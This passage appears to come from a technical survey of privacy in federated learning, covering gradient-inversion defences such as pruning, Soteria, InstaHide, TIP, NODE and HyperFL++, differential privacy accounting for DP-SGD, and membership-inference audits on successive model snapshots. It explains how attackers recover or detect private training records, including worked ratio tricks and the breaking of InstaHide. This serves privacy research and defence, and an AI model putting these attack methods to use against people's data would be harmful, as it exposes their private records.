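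They kept the model's design unchanged because clients generally reject or detect unrequested changes to it. A client could also detect the altered parameters if it looked for them. Under ARES, all the neurons in one layer have identical weights and most of the image filters just copy their input, which would be very odd in an honestly trained model. A client can also test the model on its own labelled data, where a tampered model would probably do badly. This test doesn't help in the first round, because an honest model is still untrained then and would do badly too.

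Clients can detect a server that sends them different models by comparing fingerprints, short codes computed from all the parameters, over a channel the server doesn't control. They could also mix the fingerprint into the masks, so that two clients' masks cancel only if both received the same model. Neither method helps if every client receives the same tampered model. Phone owners won't run these checks by hand, so the client software has to run them, and the server's operator often writes that software too.

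### Changing the update without a guarantee

Instead of hiding its update, a client can alter it slightly, hoping that it will still help train the model but no longer reveal the data. The usual evidence for such a defence is that known attacks fail, but an attacker who knows about the defence can adapt.

#### Pruning and rounding

Pruning, also called sparsification, keeps only the gradient entries with the largest absolute values. For the clinic's first patient, with the record (3, −1, 2), the gradient was (−2.1, 0.7, −1.4) for the weights and −0.7 for the bias. Suppose the client sends only −2.1 and −1.4. An attack that expects four numbers would treat the missing ones as zeros, so the true record would no longer fit. An attacker who knows about the pruning compares only the entries that arrived, which the true record fits exactly. Even without a search, the attacker can divide the two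 numbers to learn that the first and third measurements are in the ratio 3 : 2.

Pruning also discards the entries that attackers need least. FedLeak ignores the smaller half of the gradient, so a client that prunes that half removes only entries the attack would not have used. Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, cite several adaptive attacks that recovered private data even from very sparse updates, and Shi and colleagues list a successful attack on pruned gradients.

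Clients can also compress an update by rounding its numbers. Gong and colleagues found that the images they reconstructed got worse as clients used fewer bits. Text reconstruction may be less sensitive to rounding, since *MineGrad* did almost as well under Adam, whose first step keeps little more than the signs of the gradients.

#### Small perturbations

Text attacks provide the clearest case of a defence failing against a better attack. A small amount of noise defeated *DAGER* on a single passage but barely affected the more tolerant attack by Kalikman and colleagues, because the noise had broken *DAGER*'s test without removing the information.

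Some defences alter only one part of the update. Soteria, for example, masks entries in the gradient of the last fully connected layer, choosing them by how strongly the image affects that layer's input. An attacker can ignore this layer when comparing gradients. Du and colleagues found with GoogLeNet that leaving layers out can even improve the reconstructed image.

#### Transforming or mixing the images

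Clients can also change the images instead of the gradient. ATS, a defence from 2021, searches for transformations that make training images hard to reconstruct but keep them useful for training. Gong and colleagues attacked ATS on batches of 32 CIFAR-10 photos and recovered the transformed images at 86.8 dB. The attacker doesn't get the original photos, but a transformed photo that is still useful for training usually shows what was in the original.

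InstaHide (2020) blends each private image with several others and then flips the signs of pixels at random. Carlini and colleagues broke it soon after its release. They ignored the signs to remove the effect of the flips, worked out which blends shared a private image, and solved for the images. A client that uses an image in many blends publishes many overlapping sums, and enough of these sums determine the individual images. Networks without a server have a similar weakness.

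### Proposals from 2026

Newer defences try to hinder the attacker more than they hinder training. Wang and Su's method, TIP, adds noise only to the roughly one-tenth of convolutional channels that matter most for recognising the client's images. Within those channels, it alters only the high-frequency part of the filters, which Wang and Su associate with fine detail. They report unrecognisable reconstructions and accuracy comparable to an unprotected model's. Their formula for the amount of noise comes from differential privacy, but the differential privacy guarantee can't apply to an update in which most numbers receive no noise. The last layer stays unaltered, so the rule that reads a label from a sign still works. An attacker could also try giving less weight to the filters, as against Soteria.

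In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) add noise only at right angles to the gradient. Their method, NODE, keeps a fixed angle between the true gradient and the one the client sends, so the step still goes downhill. NODE could add the perpendicular noise (3, −9) to the courier's gradient, (−18, −6), making it (−15, −15). The ratio would then give a distance of 1 km instead of 3 km.

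Their safety theorem concerns an attacker who finds an image that produces the altered gradient exactly. If $g$ is the true gradient, $g'$ the altered one, and $\ell$ a limit on how fast the gradient can change as the image changes, then this image $x'$ must differ from the real image $x$ by at least

$$\|x'-x\|\ \ge\ \frac{\|g'-g\|}{\ell}.$$

An attacker who knows the angle can search for gradients at that angle to the altered one instead of an exact match. In the courier example, this leaves only two directions, one giving 3 km and the other a third of a kilometre. A large model allows vastly more directions, but the fixed angle still helps the attacker. Random noise in millions of dimensions is nearly at right angles to the gradient of any particular image, so the real image's gradient may still be closer in direction to the altered gradient than an unrelated image's is. Ren and Zhang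 report that NODE substantially weakened five published attacks, including the cosine search of Geiping and colleagues, at competitive accuracy. All five attacks are older than NODE, so none was designed to exploit the fixed angle.

Ren and Zhang also found an error in the formula of an earlier defence that was supposed to send a gradient at right angles to the true one. Because of the error, the gradient still pointed partly in the true direction, which is why the model learned at all. After they corrected the formula, training could fail.

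*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyperFL++, a system in which each client has a second network, a hypernetwork, that generates most of the parameters of its image model from a short private list of numbers. Clients send the server only the hypernetwork and keep the private list and the final classifying layer. According to the paper, this breaks the direct connection between the shared parameters and the data, resists gradient inversion, and matches FedAvg in accuracy and speed of learning.

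The chain rule suggests that the connection survives in a weaker form. Suppose the hypernetwork computes the image model's parameters as $\theta=\sum_r h_r\varphi_r$, where the $\varphi_r$ are the rows of a shared table and the $h_r$ are private numbers. After one plain SGD step, the gradient of each row is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi_r}=h_r\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}.$$

Every row the server receives is then the image model's ordinary gradient multiplied by one private number. The server therefore learns the gradient's direction, and the relative sizes of the rows give it the private numbers up to a common factor. HyperFL++ makes this harder to exploit because it compresses the table and clients train for several passes before they report. The server also does not receive the final layer. Testing whether these obstacles are enough would require an attack built for HyperFL++.

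## What differential privacy guarantees when every snapshot is published

The evidence for the defences described so far, apart from secure aggregation, is that attacks on them failed. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a property that a researcher can prove about a training program, and the proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It applies to the snapshots that everyone receives, which secure aggregation leaves exposed.

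### The definition

Take two training sets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one of them also contains a certain patient's record. A training program $M$ that uses randomness can produce many different outputs from each. The program is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

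In words, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. The set $S$ might contain the outputs that would convince an observer that the patient was in the data. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.7, the factor is about 2, so apart from $\delta$, the observer would conclude this at most about twice as often if the patient was in the data as if she wasn't. The output can be the final model alone or every snapshot.

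The allowance $\delta$ has to be tiny, because a program that picked one of 1,000 records at random and published it in full would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1/1000$. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) write in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* that an $\varepsilon$ of about 1 and a $\delta$ of at most one divided by the number of records give meaningful protection against membership inference.

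The definition of differential privacy implicitly assumes an observer who knows every record except the one in question. If training involves no randomness, this observer can tell whether the record was used. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) point out in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* that the observer can train the model with and without the record and check which result matches the published one.

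Later computation on the output can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The same limit applies even if a server stores differentially private snapshots for ten years and then runs a better attack on them. The guarantee doesn't hide facts about people in general, though. If a model shows that smokers in some town often develop a certain disease, an observer learns something about every smoker there, including those whose data wasn't used.

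### One private step

The standard method, DP-SGD, changes two things about an SGD step. The program computes each example's gradient separately and clips it, which means scaling it down to length $C$ if it is longer than that. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise to every number in the sum, and divides by the batch size $B$:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\frac{\eta}{B}\Bigl(\sum_{i}\mathrm{clip}_C(g_i)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Bigr).$$

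The noise multiplier $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the clipping bound $C$.

The clinic's two patients had the gradients (−2.1, 0.7, −1.4, −0.7) and (−0.3, −0.6, 0, −0.3), with the bias last. Suppose the clipping bound is 1. The first gradient has length 2.71, so the program shrinks it to (−0.77, 0.26, −0.52, −0.26). The second has length 0.73 and stays the same. Their sum is (−1.07, −0.34, −0.52, −0.56). With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise might be (0.4, −1.1, 0.7, 0.9), making the sum (−0.67, −1.44, 0.18, 0.34). The program halves this and updates the model. An observer who divides the weight changes by the bias change now gets about (−2.0, −4.2, 0.5), which resembles neither patient.

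The method needs both clipping and noise. Clipping without noise would have divided all four of the first patient's numbers by 2.71, and anyone who saw them could still have recovered her record exactly from their ratios. If the method added noise but didn't clip, an example with a large enough gradient would stand out above any fixed amount of noise.

### Two bell curves

The noise hides the first patient to the extent that an observer can't reliably tell whether she took part. Suppose the observer knows both snapshots, the other records in the batch and the patient's own record. They compute everyone else's clipped gradients and subtract them from the published sum, leaving either noise alone or noise plus the patient's clipped gradient. To tell which, they measure how far the remainder extends in the direction of the patient's gradient.

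The measurement comes from a bell curve centred on 0 if she was absent, and from one centred at most one clipping bound away from 0 if she was present. Both curves have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ clipping bounds, so their centres are at most $1/\sigma$ standard deviations apart. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no test on the output can do better than a test between these two curves.

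An observer who accepts false alarms in 5 per cent of cases will say "present" when the measurement is more than 1.645 standard deviations above 0. The chance of detecting someone who did take part is then at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac1\sigma-1.645\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With a noise multiplier of 0.25, the centres are four standard deviations apart and the observer detects the patient 99 per cent of the time. A multiplier of 1 lowers this to 26 per cent, and a multiplier of 5 to 7 per cent. Accusing people at random would give 5 per cent.

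These figures assume that "one record's difference" means adding or removing a record. Some guarantees instead compare two data sets in which one record replaces another. Replacing a gradient with one that points the opposite way can move the sum by two clipping bounds, so the guarantee is only as strong as it would be with half the noise under the first convention. With a multiplier of 5, the observer could then tell which of the two records was present with a detection rate of 11 per cent instead of 7. Published guarantees are therefore comparable only if they use the same convention.

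### A hundred snapshots

Suppose the clinic publishes 100 snapshots, uses the patient's record in every step, and adds fresh noise each time with a multiplier of 5. The observer makes the same measurement on each step and adds up the results. If the patient took part, the total shifts by up to 100 clipping bounds. The noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation grows only from 5 to 50 clipping bounds. At the maximum shift, the distributions of the total with and without her record have centres two standard deviations apart, and the detection rate rises from 7 to 64 per cent.

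In general, the distance between the centres grows with the square root of the number of steps that use the record. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, turns this into a sum. It measures privacy loss by one number, $\rho$, which for Gaussian noise is half the square of the distance between the centres:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\ \text{per step}.$$

With a multiplier of 5, each step costs 0.02 and 100 steps cost 2.

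| Noise multiplier | Detection, one snapshot | zCDP, one snapshot | Detection, 100 snapshots | zCDP, 100 snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99% | 8 | almost 100% | 800 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.5 | almost 100% | 50 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.02 | 64% | 2 |
| 50 | 5% | 0.0002 | 7% | 0.02 |

As the last row shows, publishing 100 steps as safely as one takes ten times as much noise in each step. But only the steps that use the patient's record weaken her protection. If her record enters just one of the 100 batches, the observer's chance of detecting her stays at 7 per cent.

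This calculation doesn't need to include a record's indirect effects on later steps. A record used in step 1 changes the next snapshot, which changes everyone else's gradients in step 2, and so on to the end of training. But the observer has the snapshot from which step 2 started and can recompute everyone else's gradients there, so these indirect effects give the observer no new information. Pillutla and colleagues prove this for Gaussian noise and warn that it isn't true of every kind of noise.

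In the older notation, one step with a multiplier of 5 has an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.7 when $\delta$ is 1 in 100,000. The simplest rule for several steps adds the $\varepsilon$ values and would give more than 70 for the hundred. The bell curves give about 10. Even that figure undersells the protection. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, use an inequality that connects $\varepsilon$ with an observer's rates of false alarms, $\alpha$, and misses, $\beta$:

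$$\alpha+e^{\varepsilon}\beta\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

With 5 per cent false alarms and an $\varepsilon$ of 10, the $\varepsilon$ bound alone would allow the observer to miss only about one person in 23,000, whereas the bell curves show that the observer misses at least 36 in 100. A developer who reports the zCDP or the noise multiplier, along with how often each record took part, therefore tells the public more than one who reports only $\varepsilon$.

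### Whose data, and who adds the noise

The guarantee covers whatever unit the program clips. In the clinic, each patient has one record, so clipping each record protects each patient. A keyboard user may have typed thousands of messages, and a program that clips each message separately protects only single messages. If ten of one person's messages are in the same batch and their gradients point the same way, they move the sum by ten clipping bounds. With a noise multiplier of 5, the observer would then detect that person from one snapshot 64 per cent of the time, the same rate as for a single record over a hundred snapshots.

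To protect a person, the program has to clip that person's total contribution to each step. For federated learning, Pillutla and colleagues describe clipping the client's whole update, even if it comes from many local steps. Unlike protection for single examples, this also limits what another client can infer about one participant's whole data set, as in the attacks of Melis and colleagues.

If a trusted server adds the noise, the public and the other clients are limited to the detection rates above, but the server sees every update without noise. If clients don't trust the server, each can add the full amount of noise to its own update before sending it, which is called local differential privacy. The sum then contains every client's noise, so with 10,000 clients the noise has a standard deviation 100 times what a trusted server would have needed to add.

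A third arrangement divides the noise among the clients and uses secure aggregation to hide the individual updates. With 100 clients and a target multiplier of 5, each client adds noise with a multiplier of 0.5, and the noise in the sum reaches the target. According to Daly and colleagues, Google's earlier federated system worked this way. The noise gives weak protection without secure aggregation, since a server that obtained a single update could detect its owner's participation 64 per cent of the time. If clients drop out or don't add their share of the noise, the sum has less noise than the guarantee assumes.

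### Keeping the batches secret

Choosing batches at random can help hide a person's record. Suppose training takes 10,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 1, and each record has a 1 per cent chance of entering each batch. A typical record appears about 100 times. An observer who knows which batches contained it can add up just those steps. The totals with and without the record are then centred ten standard deviations apart, so detection is practically certain. Without that knowledge, the observer must search all 10,000 steps, about 9,900 of which contain no signal from the record, and even the best test detects it only about 37 per cent of the time.

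Researchers call this gain privacy amplification by sampling. It requires that the sample be random and that nobody who sees the snapshots learn which data were sampled. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) explains why both conditions are hard to meet when the data are on people's own devices. Anyone who watches the network can see which devices take part in a step, and hiding this would essentially require every device to communicate in every step. The sample may also not be random. Google's earlier system was more likely to select phones that were available more often or at unpopular times.

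Daly and colleagues don't claim this gain even for Google's newer system, because its operator can see which encrypted uploads each round uses. They suggest that the system could either shuffle the uploads in a way that outsiders can verify, or fetch more uploads than it needs and secretly use only some of them.

### Keeping the earlier snapshots secret

The proofs behind these figures assume that the observer sees every snapshot. This simplifies the mathematics, since each step is a simple bell-curve problem once the previous snapshot is known, and the privacy losses from the steps add up. The guarantee also covers the final model, because it is the last snapshot.

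Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, calls it unrealistic to assume that an observer sees every intermediate model, because in practice developers release only the final one. The assumption is accurate in federated learning, or when a developer posts its checkpoints. According to *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024), earlier work showed that the standard accounting is tight against such an observer, so it doesn't exaggerate the privacy loss in these cases.

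The hidden-state question is whether a developer gains extra privacy by publishing only the last model. Feldman and colleagues gave the first positive answer, for training that uses each record once. Each later step adds fresh noise, which increasingly hides an earlier record's effect if the steps never push two versions of the model further apart. With a noise multiplier of 5, the privacy loss is 0.02 for the last record and a hundredth of that, 0.0002, for a record followed by 99 others. This holds even if the order of the records is public. A developer could also finish training on public data, so that plenty of noise follows even the last private record. The phrase that Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues planted faded in a similar way, even without noise.

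The condition that steps never push two models apart holds when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and smooth, and the learning rate isn't too high. The losses of deep neural networks are not convex. Feldman and colleagues also state that their method can't be used when intermediate updates are shared, as they are in federated learning.

Later researchers extended the result to programs that pass over the data many times. The standard bound grows without limit as training continues, while bounds for the last model alone can level off, as *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) notes. Most of the proofs listed in *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) need a convex loss, and some need a strongly convex one, though a few newer results relax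 these requirements.

Annamalai showed that, for some losses, hiding the earlier snapshots doesn't improve privacy. He constructed an artificial loss whose gradient performs the observer's best test on the latest step and writes the running result into the next model. The last model then contains everything the observer could have learned from the whole series, and the leakage he measured from it matched the theoretical limit. Ordinary losses aren't designed to do this, and audits of ordinary networks have generally found less leakage from the last model than the limit allows. A developer training a neural network therefore probably gains privacy by hiding the earlier snapshots, but can't generally prove it. A developer whose guarantee comes from the standard proof can publish all the snapshots without weakening it, as long as any secret batches stay secret.

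### Noise that cancels

A snapshot is the starting model minus the learning rate times the running total of all gradients so far. When each step adds fresh noise, the noise accumulates in the total. With a noise multiplier of 5, the noise in the total after 100 steps has a standard deviation of 50 times the clipping bound. Individual gradients don't need to be accurate, so the program can accept noisier steps in exchange for a more accurate total. Methods that do this are called DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader).

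In the simplest version, the program draws fresh noise $z_t$ at each step and takes back a fraction $\lambda$ of the noise from the step before:

$$\hat g_t=g_t+z_t-\lambda z_{t-1}.$$

When the program adds up the steps, most of each old noise term cancels and only the fraction $1-\lambda$ remains. The cancellation also helps the observer, because later snapshots reveal part of the earlier noise, so the program has to draw larger noise. Suppose each record enters one of 100 steps and $\lambda$ is 0.9. To match the privacy of ordinary noise with a multiplier of 5, the program must draw noise with a standard deviation of 11.5. A single step then has a noise level of about 15 instead of 5, but the total after 100 steps has a noise level of about 16 instead of 50.

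Choosing the fractions more carefully improves this further. In a 40-step simulation by Pillutla and colleagues, replacing independent noise with correlated noise raised the typical error in a single gradient from 1.10 to 1.70 but reduced the error in the running totals from 6.02 to 2.34.

More accurate totals don't guarantee a better model, since later gradients can correct some of the earlier noise anyway. Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) proved in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* that correlated noise also has an advantage in learning. In linear regression, the error from independent noise grows with the number of parameters, while the error from correlated noise depends mainly on the number of directions in which the data vary substantially, which can be far smaller. Cancelling noise helps most in the other directions,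 where gradients are too weak to correct much of it. The analysis leaves out clipping, so it describes the effect of the noise and not a complete private algorithm.

The method suits federated learning because its guarantee doesn't depend on secret batches. It requires only a limit on how often each person takes part and a minimum number of rounds between participations, since contributions close together overlap in the cancelled noise. The spacing has a large effect on how much noise is needed. For one keyboard model trained for 5,000 rounds, Daly and colleagues calculate that Google's earlier system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54 to reach the privacy level that its newer system, which controls the schedule, reached with 5.16.

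Independent noise can still be a better choice than correlated noise when secret sampling is possible and the noise is large. The usual proofs of amplification by sampling rely on independent noise in each step. Pillutla and colleagues describe combining sampling with general correlated noise as an open problem, but they give a solution for noise that cancels only over a limited number of steps.

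### Reconstruction is harder than detection

Detecting whether a person participated means learning one bit, while rebuilding a photo means learning thousands. Noise too weak to hide participation may therefore still prevent reconstruction. This matters when participation is no secret. For example, everyone may know that someone uses a social network, and the harm would come from recovering the photos they shared privately.

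Balle and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Let $\kappa$ be the chance that an attacker guesses the missing record, or the detail they want from it, without seeing the model. If training is differentially private with parameter $\varepsilon$ and $\delta=0$, the attacker's chance after seeing the output is at most $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$. With a zCDP of $\rho$, it is at most

$$e^{-\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\kappa)}-\sqrt{\rho}\right)^2},$$

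provided that $\rho$ is smaller than $\ln(1/\kappa)$.

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a car's number plate with four unknown digits, for which $\kappa$ is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the photo took part in all 100 steps at a noise multiplier of 5, so that $\rho$ is 2. The formula then limits the attacker's chance to 7 per cent. They also derived a tighter limit directly from the bell curves. When every step includes the record, this limit is the detection formula with $\kappa$ in place of the false-alarm rate, which gives 4 per cent. An observer could use the same snapshots to detect the photo's presence 64 per cent of the time.

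The protection weakens as the attacker's prior knowledge grows. If they have narrowed the record down to ten candidates, the tighter limit rises to 76 per cent. Noise that keeps a stranger from reconstructing a message may not stop a colleague who knows most of it and only has to choose between a few names. Balle and colleagues also proved a converse, that a program must be differentially private if it resists reconstruction strongly enough, even by attackers who have narrowed the record down to any two candidates.

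Hayes and colleagues tested their limit with an attacker who sees the result of every step and knows all the training data except one image. At each step, the attacker subtracts the known images' gradients and measures how well each of ten candidates' gradients lines up with the remainder. The attacker then adds up each candidate's scores over the whole run and chooses the candidate with the highest total. The success rate came very close to the limit, so the limit is a realistic estimate of what such an attacker can do. In a separate test without a list of candidates, an attack on the gradients from every step rebuilt images far more accurately than an attack on the final model at large values of $\varepsilon$.

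Two training runs with the same $\varepsilon$ can differ in how well they resist reconstruction. With $\varepsilon = 4$ and 100 steps, the ten-candidate attack succeeded about 15 per cent of the time when each batch contained 1 per cent of the data, and about 32 per cent of the time when each batch contained 99 per cent.

### The cost in accuracy

The noise that hides one person's data also reduces what the model learns from everyone else's. Hayes and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 photos, using every photo in every step. The accuracy figures in the table are theirs, and the other columns come from applying the bell-curve limit to an observer who sees every step.

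| $\varepsilon$ (with $\delta=10^{-5}$) | Accuracy | Detecting a photo, 5% false alarms | Choosing the right photo from ten | Finding a four-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 93.9% | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 100 | 91.3% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 64% | 76% | 4% |
| 1 | 61.9% | 8% | 16% | 0.03% |

A developer who only needs to stop strangers from reconstructing details of the training data might accept an $\varepsilon$ of 10 and lose about five percentage points of accuracy. One who also has to hide who took part would need an $\varepsilon$ near 1 and would lose 32 points. At an $\varepsilon$ of 100, the model is still less accurate than one trained without differential privacy, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing on this list. Even so, an attacker without any candidates would probably struggle to reconstruct a photo.

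This was also a fairly easy case, because Hayes and colleagues started from a network trained on public photos and trained only its last layer. The program adds noise to every parameter it trains, so the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. With a million parameters and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise is about 1,000 clipping bounds long. The clipped gradients of 1,000 people would add up to that length only if they all pointed in the same direction, and they don't.

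Larger batches help because the sum of the gradients grows with the number of people while the noise stays the same. Daly and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, using more phones in fewer rounds gives a better signal-to-noise ratio, though beyond some number the model learns little more from each extra phone. A keyboard maker with millions of users can use thousands of phones per round. Five hospitals that want to hide each hospital's whole contribution have no such option. With a multiplier of 5, the noise in every parameter would be as large as the maximum possible sum of the five updates. They can realistically protect only individual patients, and anyone who sees their snapshots may still learn what is true of one hospital's patients as a whole.

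## Membership tests on successive snapshots

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on what any observer can learn from published snapshots, and a privacy audit complements it by estimating a lower bound on the true privacy loss. The auditor acts as the observer, attacks the training program many times and calculates how large $\varepsilon$ must be to explain the attacks' success. A lower bound above the promised $\varepsilon$ is strong evidence of a mistake in the program or its proof. A lower bound far below the promised $\varepsilon$ is harder to interpret, because the program may leak less than the proof allows or the attack may be weak.

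### Planting a canary

The auditor picks a canary, an example that serves only as a test, and trains the model many times, adding the canary to the data in about half of the runs. An attacker who knows the canary studies whatever each run published and guesses whether the canary was in the data. The auditor then counts the false alarms $\alpha$ (the share of runs without the canary in which the attacker said "present") and the misses $\beta$ (the share of runs with the canary in which the attacker said "absent"). If training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private, the two rates satisfy the inequality from the previous section, which also holds with the rates swapped:

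$$\alpha+e^{\varepsilon}\beta\ \ge\ 1-\delta,\qquad \beta+e^{\varepsilon}\alpha\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

Solving both for $\varepsilon$ gives the floor:

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\max\left\{\frac{1-\delta-\alpha}{\beta},\ \frac{1-\delta-\beta}{\alpha}\right\}.$$

If an attacker has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and misses the canary half the time, the second fraction is about 10, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.3.

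A finite number of runs gives only estimates of the two rates, so the auditor uses the highest values compatible with the counts. This correction can remove most of the result. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) attacked CIFAR-10 models trained with an $\varepsilon$ of 4 and got 0.2 per cent false alarms and 1.7 per cent detections. These rates give a floor of 2.1 before the correction for 1,000 trials and 0.31 after it. Even an attacker who guessed right in all 1,000 trials would give a floor of only 5.60, so an audit of this size can't confirm a leak of 8 or 10.

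### Why only two snapshots matter

Michel and colleagues asked what an attacker gains from seeing a series of published model versions. In their game, data arrive in $T$ batches of $n$ records, and the developer publishes a new version after each batch. The auditor chooses a target record and a batch number $\tau$, then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the target replaces a random record in batch $\tau$. The attacker knows the target and $\tau$, sees all $T$ versions, and guesses whether the target was inserted.

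They solved the game exactly for the simplest possible model, a running average. Suppose the courier firm makes four deliveries a week and, at the end of each week, publishes the average time of all its deliveries so far. The first three figures are 10, 13 and 12 minutes. The first two reveal that the average for the second week alone was 2 × 13 − 10 = 16 minutes. If single deliveries take 10 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 4, a week's average has a standard deviation of 2. A 40-minute delivery in place of a typical one would raise that week's average by 7.5 minutes, almost four standard deviations. An average of 16 minutes therefore fits a week with the 40-minute delivery much better than a week without it.

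The proof shows that the attacker can ignore all the other published figures. The best possible test compares how probable the whole series $m_1,\dots,m_T$ is with the target and without it. Each probability is a product with one factor per version, namely the probability of that version given the one before. Before batch $\tau$, the target hasn't entered, so the factors are the same in both cases. After batch $\tau$, the target's effect is already part of the previous version, which the attacker knows, and the new batch contains no target either way. These factors are also the same. Everything cancels except the step at $\tau$:

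$$\frac{p(m_1,\dots,m_T\mid \text{in})}{p(m_1,\dots,m_T\mid \text{out})}=\frac{p(m_\tau\mid m_{\tau-1},\text{in})}{p(m_\tau\mid m_{\tau-1},\text{out})}.$$

The attacker's success depends on the batch size and on how unusual the target is, but not on when the target entered training or how many model versions followed. Michel and colleagues call this the isolation property.

An observer who has only the last version lacks this advantage. The final average of 12 minutes covers twelve deliveries, so the 40-minute delivery raises it by 2.5 minutes, about 2.2 standard deviations. After a year of weekly figures, the rise would be half a standard deviation, which is practically undetectable. In general, the signal in the last average, measured in standard deviations, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of batches.

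An attacker who doesn't know $\tau$ can test every consecutive pair of snapshots and take the highest score. With ten pairs and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on each, the overall rate is almost 10 per cent, so the attacker needs a stricter threshold. In simulations, the highest-score test got weaker as the series grew but still beat the test on the final average. If the target enters several known batches, the attacker can add up the evidence from each. The exact formulas assume normally distributed data with a mean and spread the attacker knows.

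### Testing a model's update

For a model trained with SGD, the attacker needs reference data of the same kind as the training data. From these they estimate the average gradient $\mu_g$ and a table $\Sigma_g$ of how gradients vary from record to record. They then remove from the update the step that a typical batch would have caused:

$$N=\theta_\tau-\theta_{\tau-1}+\eta\,\mu_g.$$

If the target was in the batch, $N$ tends to point along the extra step that the target's own gradient $g^*$ would cause. The main term of the test measures this agreement:

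$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\,N^{\top}\Sigma_g^{-1}\,(g^*-\mu_g).$$

The factor $\Sigma_g^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which ordinary gradients vary a lot. The test assumes that batch gradients follow a normal distribution, but an audit remains valid if they don't, because the auditor calculates the lower bound from the errors counted. A poor fit only makes the attacker's guesses less accurate.

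An attacker who can't read the parameters can still compare the target's loss on the two versions. In the courier model, the loss on the 3 km delivery fell from 9 to 5.76 in one step, a difference of 3.24 and a ratio of 1.56. The difference and the ratio are both scores from *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022). For longer series, the paper proposed comparing the first version with the last, or taking the largest change between neighbouring versions. Michel and colleagues compared only the versions just before and after the insertion.

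Jagielski and colleagues showed why neither score is always better. One training step on a record reduces its loss by a fixed ratio when the model estimates a mean, and by a fixed amount when it estimates a median. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, an attacker who learns only whether each version classifies the record correctly gains nothing from the older version.

With finer scores, having both versions of the model improved the attack substantially. A classifier trained on 1,000 pictures of clothing was updated with 10 more. Attackers with both versions could tell new pictures from unused ones with 79 per cent accuracy, while those with only the newer version managed 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. When the update used 320 new pictures, accuracy with both versions was 70 per cent. To set the threshold, the attacker used a pool of pictures that included many of the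 new ones, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

The attacker can also learn when a record entered the training data, which in a medical database may reveal when a patient fell ill. After a photo classifier had been updated eight times, the attacker correctly determined whether a photo was used in an update, and in which one, 38 per cent of the time, against 6 per cent for random guessing. Updates with unfamiliar data leaked more information. When the new photos replaced planes with cars and cats with birds, the attack's accuracy rose from 56 to 69 per cent as the replacement became more complete, probably because the model had to fit the new examples closely.

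Michel and colleagues then audited DP-SGD using a simple linear classifier of clothing pictures. They divided 2,500 training steps into five phases, each on separate data, and published a snapshot after each phase. They chose the record with the most unusual gradient out of 1,000 as the canary and planted it in the last phase. Each audit used 1,900 runs. The table shows the floors they measured.

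| Attack | Guarantee $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=4$ | $\varepsilon=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter change, phase known | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Parameter change, phase unknown | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Difference in loss | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Ratio of losses | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Last snapshot only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The canary entered training in the last phase, so no later training had weakened its effect on the final snapshot. The attack on that snapshot alone still did not detect it, but the difference in loss between the last two snapshots gave a small positive lower bound.

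Even the best floor, 0.49, is far below 8. The attacker saw only the ends of 500-step phases and treated each phase as one large step, which weakens the isolation property. It also estimated the typical gradient at the start of training, although the canary entered near the end. The test did much better in a separate experiment where all ten updates were public and had no noise. Its AUC for distinguishing runs with the canary from runs without it was near 1.0, compared with 0.80 for comparing the first and last versions. With noise for an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the test's AUC fell to 0.60.

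The experiments also compared 2, 5 and 10 published snapshots, keeping the total number of steps and the guarantee fixed. The test on the parameters gave the highest floor each time, and only its floor stayed above zero as the number of snapshots grew. Floors were also higher when the canary was inserted in later phases. The proposed explanation is that once a model has learned the typical records, the average gradient is small and an unusual record stands out.

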